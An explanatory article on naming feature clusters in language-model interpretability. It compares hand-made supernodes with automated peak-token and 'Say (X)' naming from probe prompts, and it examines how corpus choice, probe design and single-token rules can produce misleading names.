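# Naming clusters of features in language models: peak-token names, aggregated-activation names and how far to trust them

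## What a feature cluster is and what its name claims

A feature cluster is a set of features that researchers treat as one unit because they seem to do the same job inside a language model. A feature is one direction in the model's internal activity. A second network, called a sparse dictionary, learns to pick out these directions, and each one ideally stands for one recognisable pattern, such as the word "Dallas" or the state of Texas. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, give each cluster a short name and then use the names to reason about the model. A diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "Texas" leads to "say Austin" can explain how a model answers a question about state capitals, but only if the names are right.

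### Features and the evidence about them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. Its layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position with many simple units called neurons. Single neurons are poor units to study because a typical one fires for many unrelated things. The likely reason is that models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for analysing model internals.

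The usual way around the problem is to use a sparse dictionary. It takes the model's activation h at one place, a list of d numbers, and computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where z is a much longer list, often 32 times as long or more, and f keeps every entry at zero or above. The dictionary then approximates its target from z alone, as W_dec z + b_dec. Training favours an accurate reconstruction and a z that is almost entirely zeros. Each entry of z is one feature, and its value at a given token is the feature's activation there. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. About 235 of these features are active on an average token.

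Dictionaries differ in what they reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity it reads. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features approximate a step of the model's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The choice of dictionary affects how much clustering remains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at the first layer.

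This training doesn't label the features, so a researcher has to name them, using two main kinds of evidence. The first is the passages where a feature is most active, which the researcher finds by running the model over a large body of text and recording the feature's activation at every token. The second is a list of the output tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses when it is active.

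### Attribution graphs and the need for clusters

The standard worked example in this literature is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out "Texas" as an intermediate step or has memorised the sentence. They built an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. The prompt being studied is called the seed prompt.

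The nodes of the graph are the features active at particular tokens, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and "error" nodes for what the dictionary does not reconstruct. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has weight a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of their connection on that prompt. The method freezes the attention patterns at their values on the prompt, which makes these effects linear. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore add up to its activation before the threshold.

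Most nodes matter little to the answer. To rank them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to one, and call the resulting matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, gives the combined strength of all paths between any two nodes. A node's influence is the combined strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by those tokens' probabilities. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes. With default settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.

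Pruned graphs still contain many features. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports graphs of 600 to 5,000 nodes for short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that outside researchers have used for much of the later work. A further cut by influence leaves 200 to 700 features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports about 585 features for the same family of model at one pruning threshold and between 40 and 80 at a stricter one. The features available to cluster therefore depend partly on where the researcher sets the cut.

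By practitioners' estimates, an experienced person needs one to two hours to read such a graph by hand. Lindsey and colleagues write that the key mechanisms can become visible within ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours. Birardi cites a figure of about two hours from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and graphs. These estimates are for successful graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

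### How Anthropic's researchers made supernodes by hand

Anthropic's researchers made attribution graphs readable by drawing each group of related nodes as a single box, which they called a supernode. A supernode is a feature cluster, though strictly its members are pairs of a feature and a token position, because the same feature can be active at several places in a prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues began by looking at where each important feature fires and what it promotes. Some were easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, fire on a specific token or a narrow family of tokens. Output features, common in late layers, promote a specific token and got labels of the form "say X". Features in the middle layers were harder to label, so the researchers also looked at which other features these connected to. They sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels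 more reliable.

The researchers then grouped the features by different criteria, depending on the mechanism they wanted to describe. Some groups contained features that fire in similar contexts, while others contained features with similar effects on the output or similar edges. They preferred members that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering automatically, using the features' output directions or the matrix of edges, but found no automatic method that covered the range of groupings they needed.

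For the Dallas prompt, the result was a diagram of a few boxes. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". Both then promote "say Austin", which raises the probability of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues stress that the diagram is greatly simplified. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

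Hanna and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gemma-2-2B and published their annotated graph. Its five boxes contain 19 nodes in total. The "Texas" box has six members, all active on the token "Dallas" and spread from layer 4 to layer 20. The layer-20 feature is also active on the next token, "is". The annotators marked it there too but left that node outside the "Texas" box. The other boxes are "capital", "state", "preposition followed by place name" and "capital cities / say a capital city". Clusters of this size are normal for hand annotation. Across 15 human-annotated graphs for the same model, Patel and colleagues count an average of 6.6 groups with about five features each.

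Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how well the features in such a box belong together, and left readers to check the groupings for themselves. Lindsey and colleagues likewise call their labels very rough, but they fixed both labels and groupings before running the experiments that tested them, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results.

### Three claims in one name

Someone who names a cluster of features "Texas" may be making up to three claims. The input claim is that a certain kind of text activates the features. The output claim is that the features, once active, push the model towards a certain output. The sharing claim is that whichever of these claims is being made holds for every feature in the cluster, not just the one or two that suggested the name.

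The wording of a label often indicates which claim the annotator meant. A bare noun such as "Dallas" is normally an input claim, and "say Austin" is an output claim. Hanna and colleagues' label "capital cities / say a capital city" joins the two with a slash, and it is unclear whether each of the four members should satisfy both halves. On the seed prompt, both members of their cluster "preposition followed by place name" fire on "is", which is not a preposition. The label presumably describes the texts on which these features fire elsewhere, and only the "followed by place name" part applies to the Dallas prompt.

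The input claim can also be right when the output claim is the opposite of the truth. Among the late-layer features on the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues noticed one that becomes active where "Austin" is the likely next token and then makes "Austin" less likely. A researcher who read only the texts on which this feature fires would see "Austin" following the highlighted token and would naturally name the feature "say Austin". That name accurately describes when the feature fires but gets its effect backwards.

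Lindsey and colleagues often saw features of this type, which were prominent only in late layers. A similar one in their study of rhyming couplets fires before "rabbit" and suppresses that token, although it promotes the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but they are unsure. Pruning by influence does not remove such features, at least when it uses absolute values, because strongly suppressing "Austin" then counts as much as strongly promoting it. The list of tokens a feature promotes and suppresses would immediately expose the mistake, so a claim about its output based only on texts leaves out an easy check.

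The sharing claim is the hardest to pin down because it has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, every member means "Texas" wherever it fires. Hand-made supernodes usually don't meet that standard. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds to law and government in Texas, and the legal side of it has little to do with naming the capital. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" supernode, from a prompt about which sport he plays, is a more extreme case. It includes features for other celebrities and one feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They kept such members on purpose, reasoning that each shares some facet that matters on that prompt.

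That is the weak reading, which Anthropic's diagrams use. The convention is reasonable, but a supernode's name does not automatically apply to other prompts. For example, "Michael Jordan" may be a fair label for the synergy feature on one prompt and useless on another.

A name can fit every feature in a cluster and still leave out the property that matters for the model's output. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The name "digital" describes all three correctly, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym.

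### Naming first or clustering first

A researcher can either name each feature separately and then merge those with the same name, or form the cluster first and then name it.

Birardi's automated procedure names features before grouping them. It measures each feature on a few probe prompts, short texts written around the concepts in the seed prompt, and assigns it a role and a name based on the pattern of activations. Features with the same role and name then become one supernode if the assignment is stable on at least 60% of the probes. The naming rule depends on the role. A feature that responds to subject matter gets a peak-token name, which is the content word on which its activation is highest in a chosen set of texts. An output feature tends to peak on a grammatical word such as "is", so it takes its name from a content word near that peak, as in "Say (founder)". A feature that is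 active across whole phrases gets an aggregated-activation name, which is the token with the largest activation after summing or averaging over all its occurrences in those texts.

Because the procedure groups features by name, a wrong name also makes a wrong cluster. Suppose that a feature for Texas happens to peak on "Dallas" in the chosen texts. The procedure names it "Dallas" and groups it with the features for the city. The "Texas" cluster is then missing a feature that has been wrongly added to the "Dallas" cluster, and the arrow between the two clusters leaves out part of the step it was supposed to show. Naming can also split a cluster. For Huckleberry Finn, Birardi's procedure produced one supernode called "Finn" with 64 features and another called "uckleberry" with 65. Both names are pieces of the same character's name, and a human annotator might well have put all these features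 in one cluster.

If features are clustered before they are named, a bad name does less damage, because someone can replace it without changing the cluster's members. Patel and colleagues cite one such method, by Arora and colleagues, which groups neurons by their attribution profiles. The risk is that a language model can describe almost any set of features. As a baseline for their own clusters, Patel and colleagues grouped features at random and had a language model describe each group, exactly as it did for the real clusters. The model produced a description every time, whether or not the features had anything in common.

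Hand annotation does not strictly follow either order of naming and grouping. Anthropic's researchers labelled individual features before grouping them, but they could also group by edges and put features with different labels in the same box, as they did with "Michael Jordan". An annotator can go back and change a label that does not suit its neighbours. A rule that merges features with identical names cannot revise those names, so all later steps depend on the texts the names came from.

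## Choosing the texts on which features are measured

A feature's name depends on the texts used to measure the feature. Researchers use three kinds of text, each of which can make a wrong name look right: the seed prompt, the passages in a large corpus where the feature is most active, and short probe prompts written for the purpose.

The seed prompt requires the least computation, because the attribution graph already records every feature's activation on it. It is also the one text on which a name must hold if it will be used in a diagram of that prompt. But a single sentence is consistent with too many explanations of a feature. A feature that fires on "Dallas" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" might respond to that city, to any city in Texas, to any American place name or to whatever follows "containing". Its activation on the sentence could be the same in all four cases.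 The seed prompt also contains few words that could serve as names. "Texas" does not occur in this prompt, and all six features in Hanna and colleagues' "Texas" box are active on the token "Dallas", so the annotators must have got the name from somewhere else.

### What top activations depend on

A corpus has the variety that the seed prompt lacks, but the passages on which a feature fires most strongly depend on what the corpus contains.

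Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how large this effect can be. They studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, since sparse dictionaries were not yet used for this purpose. They assembled 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a special marker standing for the whole sentence, and treated each number as one neuron's activation. They then listed the ten sentences with the highest activation in each corpus.

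Neuron 221 is their main example. The Quora questions that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top passages from the question-answering dataset began with a date, such as the day in 2006 when Everton's talks about a new stadium became public. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone with only one of these corpora would have found a clear pattern and named the neuron after it.

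To see how common this was, the researchers had annotators look for a shared property in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained top activations or random sentences. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sentences. But the pattern often changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions in BERT's activation space, which there was no reason to think meaningful, produced patterns 82% of the time.

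The 14% figure understates how often people see patterns in random sentences. In a further 38% of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not, so at least one person saw a pattern in about half of them. A researcher who names features alone has no second annotator to check those judgments.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora and partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. The four corpora occupy different regions of activation space, so a linear classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. Within a region, nearby sentences tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are therefore often close together and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic.

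They also tested individual words by sorting the sentences into five equal groups by each neuron's activation and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this held for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, but only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a random ordering passes 1.7% of the time in one corpus and much less often in all four, so some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. But more than nine in ten of the associations found in one corpus failed in at least one of the others.

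These rates describe BERT's neurons and do not transfer directly to the features in an attribution graph. Training pushes a sparse dictionary towards features that fire rarely, and researchers now record activation at every token instead of once per sentence. Both changes could make top activations more reliable, but a kind of text missing from the corpus still cannot appear among them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets, and this advice applies equally to sparse features.

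Top activations also come from the extreme end of a feature's range, while its activation on the seed prompt may be much weaker. For example, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in their "Michael Jordan" cluster although it fires more strongly on "synergy". Its top-activating texts would correctly show where it fires most strongly but explain little about why it matters on a prompt about basketball.

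### Probe prompting, step by step

Probe prompts vary the text, as a corpus does, but stay close to the seed prompt. Birardi based his naming procedure on them in November 2025. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026), Birardi and Paulo extended the work to four domains of factual knowledge, where they also tested the names by changing the model's activations.

First, a language model reads the seed prompt and lists the concepts in it. It gives each concept a short label, a category such as "entity" or "relationship", and a description. For the Dallas prompt, the concepts include Dallas, Texas and "capital". A person can remove or edit concepts before the next step.

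A language model then writes a probe for each concept, keeping the general shape of the seed prompt. One of the five probes for the Dallas prompt reads "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and another reads "entity: The capital city of Texas is Austin". The other three cover Texas as a state, the idea of a capital as a seat of government, and the relation "containing". The probes repeat "is" to give features that promote an answer a familiar place to fire. Birardi used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rejected any probes that were malformed or merely repeated another.

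Next, the procedure runs the probes through the model and records each feature's activation at every token. For each feature and probe it keeps five measures:

- the similarity between the feature's activation pattern on the probe and its pattern on the seed prompt
- how unusual the activation is compared with a baseline
- the peak token
- the share of tokens with activation above the 75th percentile
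- a sparsity ratio, which is high when the activation is concentrated on few tokens

It then combines the measures across probes. If n is the number of probes counted, the quantities that matter most for assigning a role are:

- Peak consistency = (number of probes that peak on the feature's most common peak token) / n
- Distinct peaks = number of different peak tokens across the n probes
- Sparsity ratio = (peak − mean) / peak, calculated for each probe, after which the procedure takes the median
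- Function score = (number of probes that peak on a function token) / n

Function tokens are words that carry grammar, such as "is", "the" and "of". Birardi lists about 87 of them for English and treats other words as content tokens. The procedure also calculates a confidence for each type, which is the peak consistency when the feature peaks on tokens of that type.

Suppose a feature has activation 20 on one token of a ten-token probe and zero on the rest. Its mean activation is 2, so its sparsity ratio is (20 − 2)/20 = 0.9. If the peak is still 20 but the mean is 12, the ratio falls to 0.4 because the feature is active across much of the probe.

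Peak consistency also depends on n, the number of probes counted. Birardi defines it as a fraction of all probes, but an early account of the method counts only the probes that contain the relevant concept. "Dallas" appears in only one of the five probes for the Dallas prompt, so a perfect "Dallas" detector would score 1 out of 5 under the first definition and 1 out of 1 under the second. The second score is more sensible, but it is based on a single sentence.

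### From measurements to roles

Birardi assigns each feature its role with fixed thresholds, so that a user can see which condition put it there.

| Role | What the feature is supposed to do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token detector | Fires on one particular word | Peak consistency at least 0.80, at most one distinct peak |
| "Say X" | Promotes a particular output | Function score at least 50%, confidence on function tokens at least 0.90, layer 7 or later |
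| Relationship | Fires across a phrase that links concepts | Median sparsity ratio below 0.45, usually in an early layer |
| Concept detector | Fires on several related content words | Layer 3 or earlier, or confidence on content tokens at least 0.50 |

He describes the classification as hierarchical, with the single-token rule first, but the conditions overlap. For example, a diffuse feature in layer 1 qualifies as a relationship feature and also, because of its layer, as a concept detector. When several roles fit, the role is chosen by a weighted score: 40% peak consistency, 30% confidence in the role, 20% how typical the layer is, and 10% sparsity. Between 5% and 10% of candidate features are too unstable across probes to receive any role.

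Because of the layer threshold, the procedure can classify two features differently even if they have the same peaks. If a feature in layer 0 peaks on "is" in every probe, the procedure treats it as a detector for the word "is", and seven such features in the Dallas graph form a cluster with that name. A feature in layer 20 with the same peaks becomes a "Say X" feature. The difference is reasonable, since features that promote outputs are more common in later layers, but it comes from an assumption about layers and not from the probe measurements.

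The name "say X" also describes a feature's effect on the output, though it is based on where the feature fires. For example, Birardi describes a layer-20 feature that peaks on "is" and "the" in many contexts and reaches its highest activation, 63.31, just before the word "capital". He reads this as the model preparing to say "capital", which may well be right, but a feature that suppresses "capital", like the one Lindsey and colleagues found for "Austin", could produce the same measurements however many probes were used.

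### Two invented features

The early account of the method illustrates the measures with two made-up features that both respond strongly to "Dallas" on the seed prompt. Feature A peaks on "Dallas" in 90% of probes, on "Houston" in 5% and on "Texas" in 5%. Feature B peaks on "Dallas" in 40%, on "is" in 30%, on "city" in 20% and on "state" in 10%. Feature A is meant to be a stable "Dallas" detector, and feature B a context-dependent feature with several meanings.

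Feature A, a stable "Dallas" detector, has a peak consistency of 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80. But it fails the test for a single-token detector because it has three distinct peaks and the test allows only one.

If peak consistency and the number of distinct peaks are calculated from the same probes, the rule's 0.80 threshold for consistency has no effect. A feature with only one distinct peak must have a consistency of 1, and any feature that scores lower has a second peak, so the limit on distinct peaks already excludes it. The rule therefore doesn't tolerate an occasional stray peak, although it seems to. A user who wants that tolerance would have to relax the limit on distinct peaks.

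Feature A would probably become a concept detector instead, since its confidence on content tokens is 0.90. Feature B's role depends on how one reads the definition of confidence. Content words account for 70% of its peaks and "Dallas" for 40%. If confidence is measured over content peaks only, feature B scores 40/70, or about 0.57, which is enough for a concept detector unless the feature is so diffuse that it counts as a relationship. As a concept detector, it would have the same role as feature A, although the example was designed to separate the two. If confidence is measured over all the probes, feature B scores 0.40, which is too low for a concept detector.

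The percentages in the example are also finer than a typical run can produce. Measuring that Feature A peaks on "Houston" exactly 5% of the time takes at least 20 probes. With five probes, peak consistency changes in steps of 0.2, so one awkward sentence can change a feature's role.

### How robust the roles are

Birardi tuned the thresholds by hand on circuits that also appear in the evaluation, and he reports no systematic sweep of them in his paper's discussion of its limits. However, an appendix to the June 2026 version describes a limited test in which Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds up and down by 10% on about 8,000 features from the four domains. Between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features changed role, depending on the threshold.

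Those numbers are small, but the stability may come partly from the measures themselves. With five probes, lowering the threshold for peak consistency from 0.80 to 0.72 cannot change the results, because no feature can score between the two values. The test does make it unlikely that many features fall just on the wrong side of a threshold, but it doesn't show that features would keep their roles with different probes.

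In the same appendix, the researchers also tested whether four is the right number of roles. They ran several clustering algorithms on the features' measurements without using the roles as input. One method found 8 groups, another about 10, and a third 13. When they set an algorithm to produce four groups, its agreement with the four roles was about 0.51 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products.

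The roles correspond to real differences in behaviour, but they are coarse. The single-token role has the clearest problem, since its members consistently fall into two regions. Birardi and Paulo suspect that a fallback rule also assigns a different population of features to that role. If so, some features are named after a single word even though they never behaved like detectors for one.

The evidence on wording is more encouraging. For 97 entities, such as individual states and books, the researchers wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer. Features kept the same peak token across the wordings 85% to 98% of the time, and the same type of peak, function or content, 93% to 99% of the time. The overlap between the sets of features in the graphs was much lower, from 0.29 for paintings to 0.47 for states (1 means identical sets). This overlap is hard to interpret because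 it may reflect changes of state as well as wording. The comparison for states uses 1,225 pairs, the number of ways to pair 50 different states.

The failure was much more obvious when Birardi applied the English pipeline, with its English probes, to the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"). The activations were incoherent and produced no valid clusters. The probes were in the wrong language, and the list of function tokens did not include French words. Because "est" was not on the list, the procedure treated it as a content word, so a feature that peaked there looked like a detector for "est" instead of one that promotes the answer. French probes, a longer list of excluded words and some manual correction improved the result, but in November 2025 Birardi still considered the method unreliable outside English.

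### A missing concept cannot become a name

The French failure was easy to notice. A missing concept is more dangerous because the procedure still produces a plausible name, which it must choose from the words in the probes or the seed prompt.

The five Dallas probes name only two cities, Dallas and Austin, and only one state. The procedure would therefore probably name a feature that responds to any American city after whichever of the two activated it more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues' feature for law and government in Texas could be named "Texas" or "capital", but not "law". The probe template can also interfere. In an early run on the Dallas prompt, 27% of the recorded peaks fell on the word "entity" or the colon after it, which appear only because they are part of the template.

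The same feature can get different names when the probes change. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with a graph for Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento, using separate probes for each graph. The two graphs share 148 features, of which 119 kept their names. Fifteen of the other 29 changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and four changed from "Texas" to "California".

The researchers count these changes as appropriate because the new names fit the new prompt. The names may be appropriate as labels for one diagram, but they can't be right as descriptions of what the features mean. A feature that fires before "Austin" in one set of texts and before "Sacramento" in another is not specific to either city, and "say a state capital" would probably be a better name for it. Nobody could have seen this from either set of probes alone, because each contained only one capital.

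Across all pairs of states, 16% of shared features changed names in this way, and another 7% received names unrelated to each other. For books, 40% received unrelated names, though Birardi and Paulo think their keyword matching inflated this figure by handling literary names badly. A simple precaution is to include several examples of each kind of thing. If the same set of probes included Austin, Sacramento and Albany, a general "state capital" feature would fire before all three, so the narrow name would be visibly wrong.

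## Naming by the peak token

The simplest way to name a feature is to use the word on which it fires most strongly. Birardi does this for features that his procedure classifies as detectors of a single token or a concept. He uses a variant of the same rule to give "Say (X)" names to features that seem to promote an output.

### The rule

Let a(p, t) be a feature's activation on token t of text p. The rule has five steps:

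1. In each text p, find the peak token t*(p), the token on which a(p, t) is highest, ignoring the marker that opens every text.
2. Keep only the texts in which the peak token is a content token.
3. Sort these texts by the activation at their peaks and take the first peak token that is not on a blacklist of uninformative words.
4. If no text qualifies, take the token at the feature's position in the seed prompt.
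5. Merge all features with the same role and the same name into one cluster.

If K is the set of texts whose peak is a content token outside the blacklist, the first three steps amount to this:

name = t*(p̂), where p̂ is the text in K with the largest a(p, t*(p))

The blacklist mainly removes words that come from the probe template, such as "entity" and "attribute". Users can add to it, and after the French prompt failed, Birardi added "concept", "process", "their" and "based", among others.

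Because each probe contributes only its peak token, a strong response on another token can have no effect on the name. Suppose a feature reaches 19 on "is" and 18 on "Texas" in one probe, and 5 on "city" in another. The peak of the first probe is a function token, so the rule discards that probe, including the 18 on "Texas", and names the feature "city".

In an early run on the Dallas prompt, with 40 features and five probes, this filter removed 49 of the 70 recorded peaks. Thirty of those were on "is" and 19 were on parts of the probe template. Only 21 peaks remained, so at least 19 of the 40 features had no content word to be named after. Many of these features were candidates for "Say (X)" names, which don't need one, but for the rest the sorting step had very little to sort.

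The fallback in step 4 instead names a feature after the token at the position where it most influences the answer, so the name describes the feature's position in the seed prompt and not what it responds to elsewhere. The six features in Hanna and colleagues' "Texas" box are all active on "Dallas", and the fallback would probably call them "Dallas". It would also explain the cluster of seven layer-0 features called "is", because a feature that never peaks on a content word can still take the name of a function word from the seed prompt.

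### Where the rule works

Birardi reports that measuring 40 features on five probes takes 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and that grouping and naming them takes about another minute. The procedure already needs these measurements to assign roles, so naming clusters by their peak token adds almost no computing time.

A peak-token name can also be traced back to one token in one sentence, so anyone who doubts it can look at that sentence and at the feature's activation on the other words. The same activations always produce the same name, but the whole procedure isn't repeatable, because a language model writes the probes with some randomness in its wording.

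For a feature that detects a single word, the rule gives the right name almost by definition. If the feature has the same peak token in every text where it fires, all the candidates are identical, so it doesn't matter which comes first. The rule can give the wrong name when a feature has several different peak tokens, and such features often turn out to be concept detectors.

The rule appears to work for feature 1285 in layer 0, which Birardi and Paulo show under the name "iPhone". At layer 0 the model has done little to combine a word with its context, so one would expect to find features for particular words there. But only the seed prompt and one probe contain "iPhone", so the name rests on two sentences at most. These can't show whether the feature also fires on "iPad", or whether it misses "iPhones" and the lower-case "iphone". The other probes mainly help rule out the words they contain.

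### "Hopper" and "Island"

Feature 47039 in layer 4 is named "Hopper", after the painter Edward Hopper. Its highest activation, 21.4, is on that word. In a probe that doesn't mention him, it reaches 10.1 on "paintings" (47% of the peak) and 7.5 on "painter" (35%).

The feature may represent Hopper and respond weakly to related words, or it may represent painters or paintings in general, and Hopper happens to be the strongest example in these texts. The rule can't distinguish between these explanations because it discards all but the highest value. If no text had mentioned Hopper, the rule could have named the same feature "paintings", and that name would also have seemed reasonable.

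Whether "Hopper" is a good name also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. With a threshold of 15, only "Hopper" passes out of these three words. At 9, "paintings" passes too, and at 5 all three do. Readers can't tell from the name which threshold applies.

The problem is more serious for feature 81381 in layer 3, which is named "Island". Its highest activation, 11.5, is on "is". The rule skips "is" because it is a function token, and names the feature after "Island", a content word on which the feature fires less strongly. "Island" is also only half of a name, since the text is about Rhode Island.

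Layer 3 is too early for a "Say (X)" name. The feature could be one of the early detectors for the word "is", but at least one of its peaks is on a content word, and the rule ranks a single content peak, however weak, above any number of peaks on "is".

A better name is hard to choose. The feature might track Rhode Island and stay active on the "is" that follows. Or it might be an "is" feature that also responds to "Island", perhaps because both words begin with the same two letters. These explanations predict different behaviour on a sentence about Rhode Island without "is", or on a sentence with "is" about something else. A name based on either explanation would be more informative than "Island", which a reader would take to mean land surrounded by water.

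### How "Say (X)" names work

When a feature in the "Say X" role peaks on a function token, Birardi uses the nearest content token within a fixed window as X. The default window is seven tokens, although his paper gives five in one place. The direction of the search depends on the function word.

| Peak token | Direction of search | Example | Resulting name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", "was", "has", "will" | Forward | "The capital is Austin" | "Say (Austin)" |
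| "the", "a" | Forward | "capital of the state" | "Say (state)" |
| "in", "for", "with" | Forward | "located in Texas" | "Say (Texas)" |
| "of" | Backward in the written rule, forward in the code | "capital of Texas" | "Say (capital)" or "Say (Texas)" |
| "and", "or", commas, colons | Nearest on either side, forward if tied | "Texas and Oklahoma" | "Say (Oklahoma)" |

Birardi acknowledges that the code handles "of" incorrectly. The written rule is to look at the text before "of", on the grounds that "of" refers to the preceding noun, but the code looks at the text after it.

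For a "Say" name, however, the code's version makes more sense. At "of" in "capital of Texas", the model is predicting what comes next. A feature that helps with that prediction would promote "Texas" or "the", but "Say (capital)" would name it after a word the model has already read. Searching backward could help describe the subject of a phrase, but it is a poor guide to the next output. Changing the code to match the written rule might therefore make the names worse.

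The possessive "'s" has a similar problem. The written rule searches backward from it, so "Texas's capital" leads to "Texas". But the list of function tokens also includes "'s" as a short form of "is", for which the search goes forward. A rule based only on the token can't distinguish the two uses.

Searching forward has its own difficulty, because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its activity on "is" cannot depend on the word that follows. One of the Dallas probes is "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The text up to "is" fits Houston or San Antonio just as well. A feature that peaks on "is" can still be named "Say (Dallas)", because Dallas is the city in the probe.

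The name is safer when the text leaves only one reasonable answer, as in "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Even then, it depends on the model predicting the answer in the probe. The model already produces a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher could check this by recording the most likely one at the peak and comparing it with X. A match would not prove that the feature promotes the word, which takes an intervention, but mismatches would expose many doubtful names with little extra work.

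The seed prompt can't supply X when it stops just before the answer. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", no token follows "is" for a forward search to find, so the name has to come from a probe. This helps explain why "Say (Austin)" became "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, whose probes had a different answer in the same position.

A long window weakens the connection further. In "is the capital city", the next token after "is" is "the", but the search skips it and returns "capital". With a window of seven tokens, X can be a word that the model won't produce for another six steps. A shorter window would avoid some of these cases, but Birardi notes that it would also miss genuine targets further away.

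### What "Say (capital)" leaves out

Feature 74108, in layer 20, is the main published example of a "Say" feature. It peaks on "the", and "capital" is the next token, so the window causes no problem here. Birardi and Paulo give the peak value as 62.9 in their diagram and 63.31 in the caption, but the difference is too small to affect the name.

The feature also reaches 26.3 on "is" in a probe where the next word is "Austin", but only 3.6 on the "is" at the end of the seed prompt, where the model is about to answer "Austin".

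If the feature promoted the word "capital", the activation of 63 would make sense, but the 26.3 before "Austin" would be harder to explain. Perhaps the feature also promotes the names of capital cities, which would bring it closer to what Lindsey and colleagues called "say a capital" in their diagram of the Dallas prompt. But then we would expect it to respond strongly in the seed prompt, which has the same answer, and its activation there is only about one seventh of its value before "Austin" in the probe.

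The wording of the probe may explain part of this gap. The Dallas probe that ends in "Austin" names Texas directly, while the seed prompt requires the model to infer the state from "Dallas". The feature may depend on how clearly the text indicates that a state capital comes next. A better test would use sentences with the same structure but different kinds of answer, such as "The capital city of Texas is" and "The largest city in Texas is". If the feature fired equally on both, it would have little to do with capitals.

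Someone comparing Birardi's graph with the one by Lindsey and colleagues could also easily mistake "Say a capital" and "Say (capital)" for the same cluster. The first label means that the model is preparing to name a city such as Austin, and the second means that it is preparing to produce the word "capital".

"Say (founder)" may have the same ambiguity. The strongest activation Birardi and Paulo show for this feature is on "by" in the seed prompt. In a text about who founded a company, "by" normally comes before a person's name, not the word "founder". The feature may therefore promote the names of founders, in which case "founder" is the category of the answer, although the label makes it look like the answer itself.

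### Names cut short

Both rules produce a single token, which is a problem for names that span several tokens. Birardi acknowledges that "New York" and "United States" need manual correction, because the current procedure doesn't treat them as units. His comparison of the Dallas and Oakland graphs contains a cluster called "United", whose name almost certainly comes from "United States" in the probes.

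The two rules can also keep different parts of the same name. A feature that responds to all of "New York" can't detect the full name until the model has read "York", so it will often peak there and be named "York". "Island" lost the start of its name in the same way. A feature that promotes "New York" is named after only the first token, as "Say (New)". Someone who sees an arrow from "York" to "Say (New)" in the diagram might not realise that both refer to the same place.

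Using the first token in a "Say" name has some justification. The model produces text one token at a time, so a feature that promotes "Salt Lake City" would first have to promote "Salt". The name "Say (Salt)" is literally correct, but it would mislead anyone who doesn't know the prompt.

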